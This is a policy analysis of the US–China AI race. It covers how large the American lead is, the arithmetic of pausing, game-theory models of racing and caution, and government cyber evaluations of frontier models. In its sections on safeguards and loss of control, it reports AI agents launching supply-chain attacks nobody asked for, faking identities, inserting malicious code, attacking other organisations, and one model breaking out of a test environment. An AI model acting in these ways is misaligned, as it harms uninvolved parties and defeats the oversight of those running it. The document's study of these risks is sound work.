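| 18 points | 24 months | 23 months | 1 month earlier | 6 months earlier |
| 20 points | 24 months | 21 months | 3 months earlier | 6 months earlier |

In the last two rows, China crosses the threshold first and the United States second. The risk of losing control of an AI system arrives at most three months sooner, while the period in which only one country has the capability shrinks from six months to between one and three. A change in which country leads would therefore affect relations between states more than the date of the first dangerous system. That date would move further for more distant thresholds.

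The first date could also come later. If an electricity shortage cut American progress to 10 points a year while China continued at 14, China would cross first, but after 30 months rather than 24.

A contest that sped up both countries would have a larger effect than either. If both gained 18 points a year, the United States would cross after 19 months, five months earlier than in the first row, with no change of leader.

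Some evidence suggests that rivalry speeds up technological development. The United States created its space agency within a year of Sputnik. After DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would bring some releases forward. ABC News reports that top Chinese leaders have called for faster AI development and technological self-reliance, although they also want to control the risks.

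However, the highest American score on the ECI has risen in nearly a straight line since September 2024, with no visible change after DeepSeek-R1. American companies already had strong reasons to hurry because they compete with one another for customers. Making chips and training models also takes time, however worried companies are about a rival. This evidence isn't conclusive, since the line might have been less steep without Chinese competition. Still, over a few months, rivalry probably affects release dates more than progress itself. Earlier releases leave less time for testing, so rivalry could raise the risk even if risky systems were first developed no sooner.

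### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI has built a test that shows when AI models become able to take over a company network. The test, called The Last Ones, uses a simulated network with about 20 machines in four sections. An attacker has to complete 32 steps to take it over, starting with a survey of the network. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model gets access to the network and up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

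AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish its multi-step cyber test, in three of ten attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to finish, in two of ten attempts. AISI dates both models to April, so for a few weeks at most, Anthropic was the only company known to have this capability.

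When UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July, it completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. Moonshot AI had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it later published them under a custom licence. If Moonshot AI kept to its plan, this capability was available in an open-weight model less than two weeks after it was available in a Chinese one.

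China matched the first success 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and almost five months after Anthropic's staff reportedly got the model on 24 February. The April date is the right starting point for misuse by customers, and the February date is the right one for loss of control.

### What one success in ten attempts can show

One success proves that Kimi K3 can do every step in a single run. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Real networks are harder to attack than The Last Ones, which has no defenders or security software, contains an attack route that its builders planted, and doesn't penalize a model for setting off an alarm.

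Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. If the true rate is exactly 10%, the model had a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts, and there would then be no recorded Chinese success in July. The first date is uncertain for the same reason. Claude Opus 4.6 may already have had the capability in February, since a model that succeeds one time in five fails ten times in a row about 11% of the time.

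The average number of steps is more informative because it uses all ten attempts. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 of Claude Opus 4.6, which was five months old. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps; one of them finished in six of its ten attempts and another in seven. Kimi K3's average had not yet matched that of Mythos Preview.

Reliability matters less to an attacker who can keep retrying on an undefended network. If a model succeeds in 10% of attempts, the attacker needs about 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. A full run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost AISI about $85, so 22 runs would cost less than $1,900. On a defended network, the first failure might alert the owner, so a model that usually fails would be much less useful.

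Kimi K3 did worse at exploit development, the skill of turning a known flaw into a working attack. UK AISI and CAISI tested the models on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The best American models gained full control, meaning they could run any code, in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Kimi K3's overall score was 32%, against 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and 76% for the American models.

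The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation explains the model's weakness at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a developer that trained on Claude's answers would copy its general skills but get few examples of hacking. If so, safeguards protect the American lead in the most dangerous skills, and estimates based on the general gap will be too early in predicting when a Chinese model will match those skills. But Moonshot AI may simply have trained less on hacking, and no published test shows which explanation is right.

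The security company Irregular ran its own tests on Kimi K3 and reports in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the model was the first open-weight model to solve one of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. No publicly evaluated model had solved any by the end of 2025, and closed models began to solve them in early 2026. Kimi K3 made progress on Irregular's hardest tasks, which involve finding new flaws in real software, but had no confirmed success.

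### How far open-weight models trail in cyber skills

AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The estimate is based on tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and predates the Kimi K3 results. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, from exercises for people with little security training to problems for experts with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro about as well as one released five months earlier.

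On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier. AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has many of them and only a few simulated networks. It made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

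In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry gets a similar figure from Epoch AI's cyber index, where the best open-weight model is Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. These lags are close to the six-month lag in general capability, so planners have little reason to use a different number for cyber skills.

However, AISI warns that its figure doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Another jump followed on a harder test called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as a simulated research company with stronger security, into which AISI planted no route. Both Astra models, which are OpenAI's, took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, according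 to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

Zero Energy was still easier than many real targets. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections, nobody was watching for intruders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The NCSC thinks it is possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided, but it says the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

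| Test result | First developer | Chinese developer | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes The Last Ones at least once in ten attempts | Anthropic, April 2026 | Moonshot AI, July 2026 | Kimi K3, when its weights came out |
| Finishes it at least six times in ten | An American developer, by July 2026 | No published success | No published success |
| Takes over Zero Energy | OpenAI, in tests published in December 2026 | No published success | During 2027, by the NCSC's forecast |

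The NCSC's forecast adds a lag of four to six months to the American date. Starting from GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, the forecast is January to March 2027. The wider range of "during 2027" is more sensible after such a large jump.

### Testing, safeguards and open release

How the first dangerous system reaches the public also depends on which country builds it. If American developers build it, it will probably be a closed model with filters, and outside testers may see it before most users do. If Chinese developers build it, they may release the weights within weeks.

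Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits or attacking the simulated network. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused one of UK AISI's tasks, but it complied after a few more requests. American developers' filters are stronger, so AISI and CAISI had to switch them off to measure what the models could do. Together with Anthropic's finding that few leading Chinese laboratories publish safety evaluations, this is good evidence that American releases are better protected against misuse.

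The evidence on loss of control is much less favourable to American laboratories. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that in 29.2% of cases in AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra launched attacks nobody asked for. It invented false identities and slipped malicious code into simulated open-source projects. Those attacks affected no real systems, unlike the one on Hugging Face.

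A Chinese model, Kimi K3, also broke out of a British government environment for cyber tests, the American security firm Frontier Security says, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). The article mentions comparable breaches at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. More of the known incidents are American, but this may only reflect more testing and disclosure. The published cases give no good reason to expect that either country's laboratories would keep control of a much more capable system.

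Open release also has advantages. Organisations can run an open-weight model without sending their data to its developer, and AISI uses such models for safety research that requires access to the weights. Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight off OpenAI's agents.

Chinese practice is also changing. In the autumn of 2026, Moonshot AI announced that it had removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro because it did not want to release weights that would advance the frontier of cyber capability. The model scored 81% on the company's own test, against 90.5% for a similar version without the restriction, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Nobody has verified these figures. Even if they are accurate, the restricted model is better at hacking than its predecessor, and someone with the weights could train it further. To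 make the comparison, Moonshot AI must also have a more dangerous version in-house, so a Chinese company can have a capability some time before it appears in an open-weight model.

### What each government oversees

The Chinese government has more formal power over releases. Since 2023 it has required companies to register chatbots offered to the Chinese public. The checks mostly cover political and other forbidden content. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of tools that use AI to generate malware and restrict exports of tools that search for software flaws.

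Until the final rules take effect, companies must register before they export any listed technology, including by licensing it for use abroad. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) reports that the registration form requires details such as the recipient, the purpose and the estimated value. Safety test results are not among the details the article lists.

So far the controls look permissive. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) reports that the two companies completed the approval procedure within about a week, and that companies can still sell access to restricted models over the internet. The Standard's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* adds that the commerce ministry promised simpler licences for open-source exports. But Beijing can still use the rules to hold back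 a particular model, which would delay its misuse.

In the United States, CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It has learned a good deal about dangerous capabilities this way, but it can't block a release. An American lead therefore means that the first dangerous system would come from companies that test more openly, under a government with fewer formal powers to stop them.

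### Whether Beijing is seeking human-level AI

Many Americans who argue for racing China assume that its government wants to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans at most intellectual work, before the United States does. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AGI first.

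Chinese statements give this view some support. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean AGI but can also mean general-purpose AI, such as today's chatbots. Company leaders have been clearer that they are pursuing AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described it as his goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that it was his company's main objective.

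Those who doubt that China is racing to AGI point to the state's plans and spending. The AI Plus plan of 2025 sets targets for the use of AI in industry and daily life. In January 2026, Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off on buying Nvidia's H200 chips, which a government racing to AGI would be unlikely to do. Beijing also did not begin pooling its companies' compute in 2026, although the AI Futures Project had assumed it would.

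The sceptics have the better evidence for the period up to 2026. Beijing appears to value chip independence and industrial uses more than reaching AGI quickly. This evidence is a weaker guide to later years, because a government can keep an AGI programme secret or start one in response to a shock, much as the United States responded to Sputnik with new programmes.

If the Chinese government doesn't have this aim, China would probably reach thresholds close to human-level research ability later, since no company could gather as much compute as the state. The government's aim matters much less for cyberattacks, because the first Chinese model to complete The Last Ones was a commercial product from Moonshot AI, and the Chinese state could use its published weights like anyone else.

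## How much slowdown a lead allows

A country with a lead can slow down for a while and still be ahead when it speeds up again. In a passage of *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Qian quotes, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead authoritarian states, chiefly China. If they slow down by more, Chinese projects that have kept up their pace will pull ahead.

### Spending a lead on safety

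Amodei wants the extra time because of the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn from them how a capable system might deceive or attack. Researchers can learn this from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels would greatly reduce the risk.

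But a year or two is longer than the current lead. The United States is about seven months ahead, or nine counting unreleased models, so by Amodei's own rule the democracies could not gain even one year by themselves. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for by 2028 would be enough. Amodei therefore asks for stricter export controls, action against distillation, and talks with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* objects that he wants the United States both to slow down and to widen its lead. A longer lead does allow a longer slowdown, but the two aims conflict in diplomacy, because a government that is losing access to chips has less reason to trust the country that cut it off.

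Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in *Situational Awareness* in 2024. He wrote that a healthy lead would let the United States use part of it to get safety right. For example, the country might move much of its compute to safety research, or delay for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. He thought this would be possible with a two-year lead, but that with a two-month lead, fear of China would push the United States through the most dangerous period without stopping. Anthropic's 2026 safety policy similarly makes pausing conditional on having a significant lead.

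Aschenbrenner and Amodei disagree about when to use the lead to slow down. Aschenbrenner would save it for the decisive months, while Amodei thinks those months have begun. The timing matters because slowing down uses up the lead. If the United States had a seven-month lead and used five months of it in 2027, it would have only two left for a worse emergency in 2028, unless it rebuilt the lead in between.

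### The arithmetic of a pause

Suppose that the leader is L months ahead and stops for P months, and that the follower's pace doesn't depend on the leader. The pause then delays the first dangerous system anywhere by

delay = the smaller of P and L

If the United States leads China by seven months, a four-month American pause delays the first dangerous system by four months and leaves a three-month lead. A 12-month pause delays it by only seven months, because China reaches the danger threshold seven months after the United States would have. The other five months delay only the American system, and China ends up five months ahead.

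The result changes if the follower needs a leader to copy. Suppose Chinese progress slows to half its usual pace while American developers pause. China then needs 14 months to catch up. During a 12-month pause it makes six months' worth of progress, so the United States is still one month ahead when the pause ends. If the danger threshold lies just beyond the best American models, the pause delays reaching it by the full 12 months.

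Half speed is a reasonable assumption for Chinese developers working without American advances. ChinaTalk estimates that they would take 13 to 14 months to reach today's frontier, about twice as long as they take now. If distillation is worth 3 to 7.5 months, as the evidence on copying suggests, the longest pause that keeps the lead is between 10 and 14.5 months.

Pacing usually means slowing down rather than stopping. If the leader moves at a fraction u of its usual pace and the follower at a fraction v of its own, the follower draws level after L / (v − u) months. By then the leader is behind its original schedule by

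L × (1 − u) / (v − u) months

The table uses a lead of seven months.

| Leader's pace | Follower's pace | Months until the follower draws level | Delay gained by then, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Usual | 7 | 7 |
| Stopped | Half | 14 | 14 |
| Half | Usual | 14 | 7 |
| Half | Three quarters | 28 | 14 |
| Half | Half | Never | No limit |

If the follower keeps its usual pace, the leader can sustain a gentle slowdown for longer than a full stop before losing its lead, but the total delay is no greater. If the follower slows down as much as the leader, the lead does not limit the slowdown. Amodei's rule is therefore correct for the two rows in which China keeps its usual pace, and too strict for the others.

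All five rows assume that both countries were moving at the same pace beforehand and that the leader can return to its old pace immediately. The second assumption may be optimistic, since a company that stops training for a year could lose staff and investors.

### Limits on compute and delays to release

In December 2026, ChinaTalk examined how different kinds of American slowdown would affect Chinese AI, and concluded that the United States could probably regulate its developers without first reaching an agreement with China. The analysis built on IFP's work on copying and on proposals from the AI Futures Project, Anton Leicht of Carnegie and Avi Parrack of Forethought for how the United States could pace AI development.

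One kind of slowdown limits what companies may use to develop new models, such as compute or AI systems that help with the work. ChinaTalk expects such limits to shrink the lead but not eliminate it, because each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the step before. A company that gives up half its compute therefore loses much less than half its progress.

The compute formula suggests that, with effective compute growing 13-fold a year, halving American compute would shorten the lead by about three months once the limit has taken full effect. The leading American laboratories would still have eight times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which alone is worth just under ten months. If copying still let China make up 6.5 months, about three months of lead would remain. In that case, cutting American compute to a quarter would remove the lead entirely. But if copying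 recovers half of whatever lead compute provides, three months would remain even after that larger cut. ChinaTalk's conclusion is therefore fairly safe for a moderate limit and uncertain for a severe one.

A limit on automated research is harder to assess. If AI were doubling the speed of American research, a ban on using it would cut the pace in half. Chinese developers could keep automating with whatever models they had, and if that kept them at their usual pace, they would catch up in 14 months. The United States would also give up the advantage that could make its lead grow. However, automated research is what Amodei most wants to slow down, so a rule that exempted it would miss much of the risk.

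The other kind of slowdown lets companies keep building at full speed but makes them test each model longer before releasing it. ChinaTalk points out that this isn't pacing. It protects customers and delays misuse by outsiders, but does nothing about a system that escapes control inside the company that built it.

Release delays might lengthen the American lead. If American companies held their models for an extra six months, the gap between public models would at first shrink from seven months to one, and the press would probably report that China had caught up. But Chinese developers would be learning from older American models. If they depended entirely on copying, they would fall back by six months, and the true gap, which includes unreleased models, would grow from nine months to 15. If they didn't depend on copying at all, it would stay at nine. ChinaTalk expects the true gap at least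 to stay the same, since China would have less to follow.

### How soon a follower would slow down

The weakest part of this analysis is the assumption, in the half-speed calculation, that Chinese progress slows on the first day of an American pause. A follower seven months behind would still have seven months of better American models to learn from, and those models would remain available to buy.

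A more realistic assumption is that copying helps less as the gap closes. If China starts at its usual pace and slows steadily to half that pace as it approaches the frontier, it draws level after 9.7 months. A 12-month pause would then end with China about one month ahead, rather than the United States one month ahead, as in the simpler calculation. The possible pause is still longer than Amodei's rule allows, but by less than three months rather than seven.

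American defences may not do much to prevent copying, because programming is the hardest skill to protect. ChinaTalk explains that companies can hide a model's reasoning but not its actions. When a model edits files and runs tests for a customer, much of the work happens on the customer's computer, so a Chinese laboratory using the model can record its actions, check the code by running it, and train on what works. Resellers in China also provide access to Claude through foreign servers, and some sell their customers' questions and Claude's answers as training data. Programming skill is useful both for building AI and for breaking into computers, so copying would probably continue where it does the most harm.

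Chip shortages could slow China down even if copying were worth nothing. A person familiar with Moonshot AI's operations said that the time between its major models could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its foreign compute, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). That would be roughly half speed. The slowdown could be smaller, though, because the US government reviews requests case by case and may not cut off all foreign compute, and because a company that releases less often may improve more with each release.

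Different Chinese companies would feel these pressures at different times. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that measures against distillation affect updates to existing models soonest, while limits on foreign compute affect the large training runs behind new ones. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, expects Moonshot AI and Alibaba to suffer more than developers that already work with Huawei. He calls 2027 a critical year for learning whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. An American slowdown in 2027 would therefore shrink the lead less than one that came after Chinese companies had made their chips work for such runs.

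### The case for relying on compute

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's rule should be based on the US lead in compute rather than in research. He estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China, which he considers a lead of several years, while its research lead is a few months. He would cap the compute that laboratories use for research but let them sell and use AI freely. If the research lead disappeared, the United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers as China in its economy and armed forces.

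More compute also helps the leader recover. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart and could do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. These figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, so a laboratory that halved its research compute would keep about 70% of its speed. The American laboratory could match its Chinese rival's pace with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety and security.

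Parrack also doubts that racing is as fast as it looks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and the company has had to notify more than 100 organisations about the behaviour of its agents. If accidents delay a company by two months a year, it could work a sixth more slowly and make the same progress, provided that the slower pace prevented the accidents, which nobody has shown. His point about theft is stronger. A lead is of little use if another state can steal the weights, and slower development would give laboratories time to improve their security.

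Competition among American laboratories would use up part of the country's compute advantage. He calculates that if China put half of its compute into research and only one American laboratory matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left for other uses as China. If four competing laboratories each matched it, the ratio would be 14, which is still a very large advantage.

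Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and the United States couldn't. By the AI Futures Project's figures, the leading American company would then have only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as a single Chinese project. Under the square-root rule, its research would be 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as the Chinese project's, rather than 1.9 times. A failure of export controls would weaken the argument more, since the whole argument depends on China having few chips. Having more AI workers also doesn't help much if one better system can break into the other side's computers.

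Ordinary safety rules would reduce a lead far less than any of these slowdowns. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years, and argues that safety rules affect the race so little that they might help or hurt. This is a good reply to people who oppose testing requirements because of China, but it doesn't settle whether the United States could pause for a year without losing its lead.

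### A model of racing and caution

A follower's pace depends on how careful it chooses to be, as well as on chips and copying. That choice depends on what the leader does. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this with a simple mathematical model.

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of caution s between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

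Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the best team is ahead of the next by Δ. The follower can win only if it chooses a caution below s − Δ, where s is the leader's caution. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore holds back as long as s is no larger than Δ/e, and the leader chooses

s = Δ / e, or 1 if that is smaller

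The leader's caution grows in proportion to its lead until it takes every precaution available.

Suppose full caution would slow a developer by ten months. With total enmity, a leader seven months ahead exercises 70% of full caution, which leaves a 30% risk of disaster. A leader two months ahead exercises 20%, which leaves an 80% risk. A leader two years ahead can exercise full caution. These percentages are illustrative, but they match Aschenbrenner's contrast between a short lead and a long one.

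With less enmity, the leader can slow down by more than its lead. If enmity (e) is 0.5, a seven-month lead is enough for full caution, even though full caution takes ten months. The follower, China, could then win only by taking less than a third of full caution, and it prefers a safe American victory to a Chinese one that would probably end in disaster. Amodei's rule therefore describes a completely hostile race. A government can gain time by making losing less frightening for its rival, as well as by extending its lead.

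*Racing to the precipice* also shows that knowledge of rivals can raise the danger. In one example, two completely hostile teams each have a capability that is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 2. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its own choice alone, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both capabilities are public. A team that doesn't know where it stands gains too little from taking risks. When both teams know they are nearly level, the leader has to give up almost all caution to stay in front.

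Governments still have reason to measure the gap despite this result, because an agreement would be impossible to enforce without measurements. They couldn't remain completely ignorant of the gap anyway, since companies reveal much of what their models can do when they release them. But the result is a reason to be careful with headlines about a tie. Extra teams also raise the danger, according to Armstrong and colleagues, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

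The model is heavily simplified. Teams choose their level of caution only once, and a follower can't copy the leader. Another assumption is that a leader that can be careful without losing its lead will be careful.

### When only the leader wants to pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of model to two states that each either race or pause. A state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on the size of the lead, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control of AI, and how certain the states are that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is possible. The model also allows the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the benefit of winning, which the paper presents as an addition to earlier models.

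Four situations can result:

- **Both pause** if each considers a catastrophe bad enough.
- **Both race** if each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- **Either can happen** if each would pause provided that the other did, so that trust decides.
- **The leader pauses and the follower races** if the leader is confident enough to be careful and the follower sees a chance to overtake.

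The last situation worries Amodei, and he wants export controls to remove the follower's chance. The New Indian Express replies that in this model the situation ends when the follower becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. That goes too far, because the model also includes the size of the lead, which depends partly on compute. But Amodei's essay does give persuasion little space. The New Indian Express counts three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

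Roussel and colleagues give the follower a fixed capability. If Chinese progress depends on American progress, this makes a pause look riskier than it is. They also take the 15% from surveys of researchers, who disagree widely, and assume that governments can only race or stop, although real governments have more choices. The paper has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

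### No lead feels large enough

Even if a lead is large enough to allow a slowdown, a government may never feel safe enough to slow down. Qian notes that Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible", a goal that doesn't specify when slowing down becomes acceptable. She argues that the American fear of China is mainly psychological and that benchmark results do little to calm it. "Get ahead first" can then become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of development.

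American officials have mostly talked in the way she describes. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", as 80,000 Hours reports. President Trump opposes slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium in September 2026 because the country would lose its edge over China. In these statements, none of the three said how long a lead would have to be to allow a slowdown.

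One reply to Qian is that a longer lead is always better if a few months could decide a war. Aschenbrenner thinks they might, because AI could go from roughly human level to far above it in months. If he is right, the officials are not being irrational, and the disagreement is about how fast AI will improve and how quickly an army can use it. If events move more slowly, Qian's objection is hard to answer.

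A government could avoid the problem by first deciding what safety work it needs to do before the next step in capability, instead of starting from the size of its lead. It would then estimate how long that work takes and add a margin for errors in measuring the gap. The margin has to be large, because the uncertainty in Kimi K3's score alone meant the gap could have been anywhere from three to seven months. A government that wanted to be nearly sure of staying ahead of an independent follower could have counted on only about three months, which would be enough for a longer round of testing but not for a new research programme.

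Some people reject this calculation because they think a company or country that might be building something lethal should stop, whatever its rivals do. The blogger Scott Alexander calls this strategy "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA) and opposes it. He supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen, and he expects careful people to do more good inside the companies if the race goes on. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that anyone who continues needs a very good reason, and that people who leave major laboratories while raising the alarm do have an effect. The size of the lead matters much less to those who agree with Mowshowitz.

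### Provoking a race or an attack

Attempts to extend a lead may also make the follower more dangerous. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that these same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, because a rival that expects the winner to dominate it has strong reasons to go to war first, and because hurried development makes loss of control more likely. The paper also argues that a race would undermine liberal democracy.

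Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too, and races only out of fear that the other won't. Proof that the rival has stopped would then be enough to end the race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so a promise to stop is worthless. Their conclusion holds for a government whose leaders take loss of control seriously, but not for one whose leaders think only of winning.

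In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state which sees a rival about to gain dominance through AI will sabotage the project, with cyberattacks on training runs or, if necessary, strikes on data centres. They expect this threat to deter each side from seeking dominance, much as nuclear weapons deter a first strike. If they are right, a long lead isn't safe to hold, because the follower has more reason to attack as the leader gets closer to dominance.

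Aschenbrenner also foresaw a strong incentive to disable the other side's data centres before it was too late. He proposed that once an American victory was certain, the US should offer China non-interference in its affairs and a share of the benefits in return for rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous AI. This is the least convincing part of his plan, because a follower that believes it is about to lose permanently has the most reason to attack and the least reason to trust such a promise. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), it would fear that a decisive advantage would replace a world of independent states with one in which a single state ranks above the rest.

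The threat of sabotage deters the leader only if the follower knows how far the leader has got and can reach its computers. A government might also mistake an ordinary training run for a bid for dominance. A visible slowdown could reduce this danger by showing that the leader isn't rushing.

But China may not see it that way. *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, repeats comments from the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, says no company will really slow down, though all of them want the others to. Li Yong, a researcher at a Chinese trade association, calls the safety argument a cover for companies whose huge investments have not given them an overwhelming edge. Both outlets have an interest in making the United States look insincere, so the comments are weak evidence of what the Chinese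 government thinks. They still show how easily an offer to slow down loses its effect when paired with tighter chip controls.

### Whether companies would spend the lead on safety

A lead gives developers time, but they may use it to build more capable systems. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He defends Anthropic's place at the frontier by arguing that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that such a company also pulls its rivals into a race towards superintelligence. He considers this a poor trade as long as even the best safety practices are inadequate, and notes that Amodei himself admits a company can set an example from second place.

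Competition between American companies makes it harder to use the lead to slow down. The United States is about seven months ahead of China, but a single company may be only weeks ahead of the next American one. If that company pauses alone, it loses customers long before China catches up. Companies can therefore use the national lead only if they slow down together. Antitrust law makes this difficult, because companies that agree to limit their progress can look like a cartel. The New Indian Express reports that Amodei wants an antitrust waiver.

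OpenAI's pauses and its cancelled release show that a company will sometimes give up time for safety even without such a waiver. However, OpenAI did so after its agents had attacked other organisations, rather than in advance. In November 2026, Amodei proposed that legislation require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with the same access as employees. These inspectors could see whether a company was using a slowdown for safety work or to prepare its next model.

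### An agreement with China

If China slowed down as well, the size of the lead would matter much less. In the table, a follower at half speed never catches a leader at half speed, however small the gap. Amodei proposes to approach China in four steps, according to The New Indian Express. The lowest is a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, the third is a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and the highest is a full pause.

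Verification is the main difficulty. Amodei models his speed limit on the Cold War SALT agreements, but those capped missiles, which satellites could count. The New Indian Express points out that a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. In 1963 the nuclear powers banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, because they couldn't detect underground tests from a distance. By analogy, the first agreements on AI would cover what outsiders can see, such as the number of chips in a data centre. Amodei concedes that companies may find ways round limits on inputs such as chips.

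Aschenbrenner considers an AI treaty fanciful. He argues that Cold War arms agreements worked because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a country gained nothing by cheating and building a few more. But if a lead of a few months in AI is decisive, a country would gain an enormous advantage by breaking the treaty.

A lead gives a country more time to respond if the other side cheats on an agreement to stop AI development. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead when both countries agree to stop. If China cheats at full speed, it needs seven months to catch up. Inspectors who discover the cheating within three months leave the United States at least four months to respond. If the lead were only two months, discovering the cheating after three would be too late. China doesn't have this protection, because the United States would already be ahead if it cheated, so China would need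 faster inspections. A lead is therefore useful to a country that wants an agreement, but a longer lead makes the agreement harder for the other side to accept.

The two governments are far from any such arrangement. The concrete step Amodei could cite in November 2026 was a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The White House had announced it in September, around a Chinese state visit, along with encouragement for further cooperation. A hotline can stop one side from mistaking a runaway system for an attack, but it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

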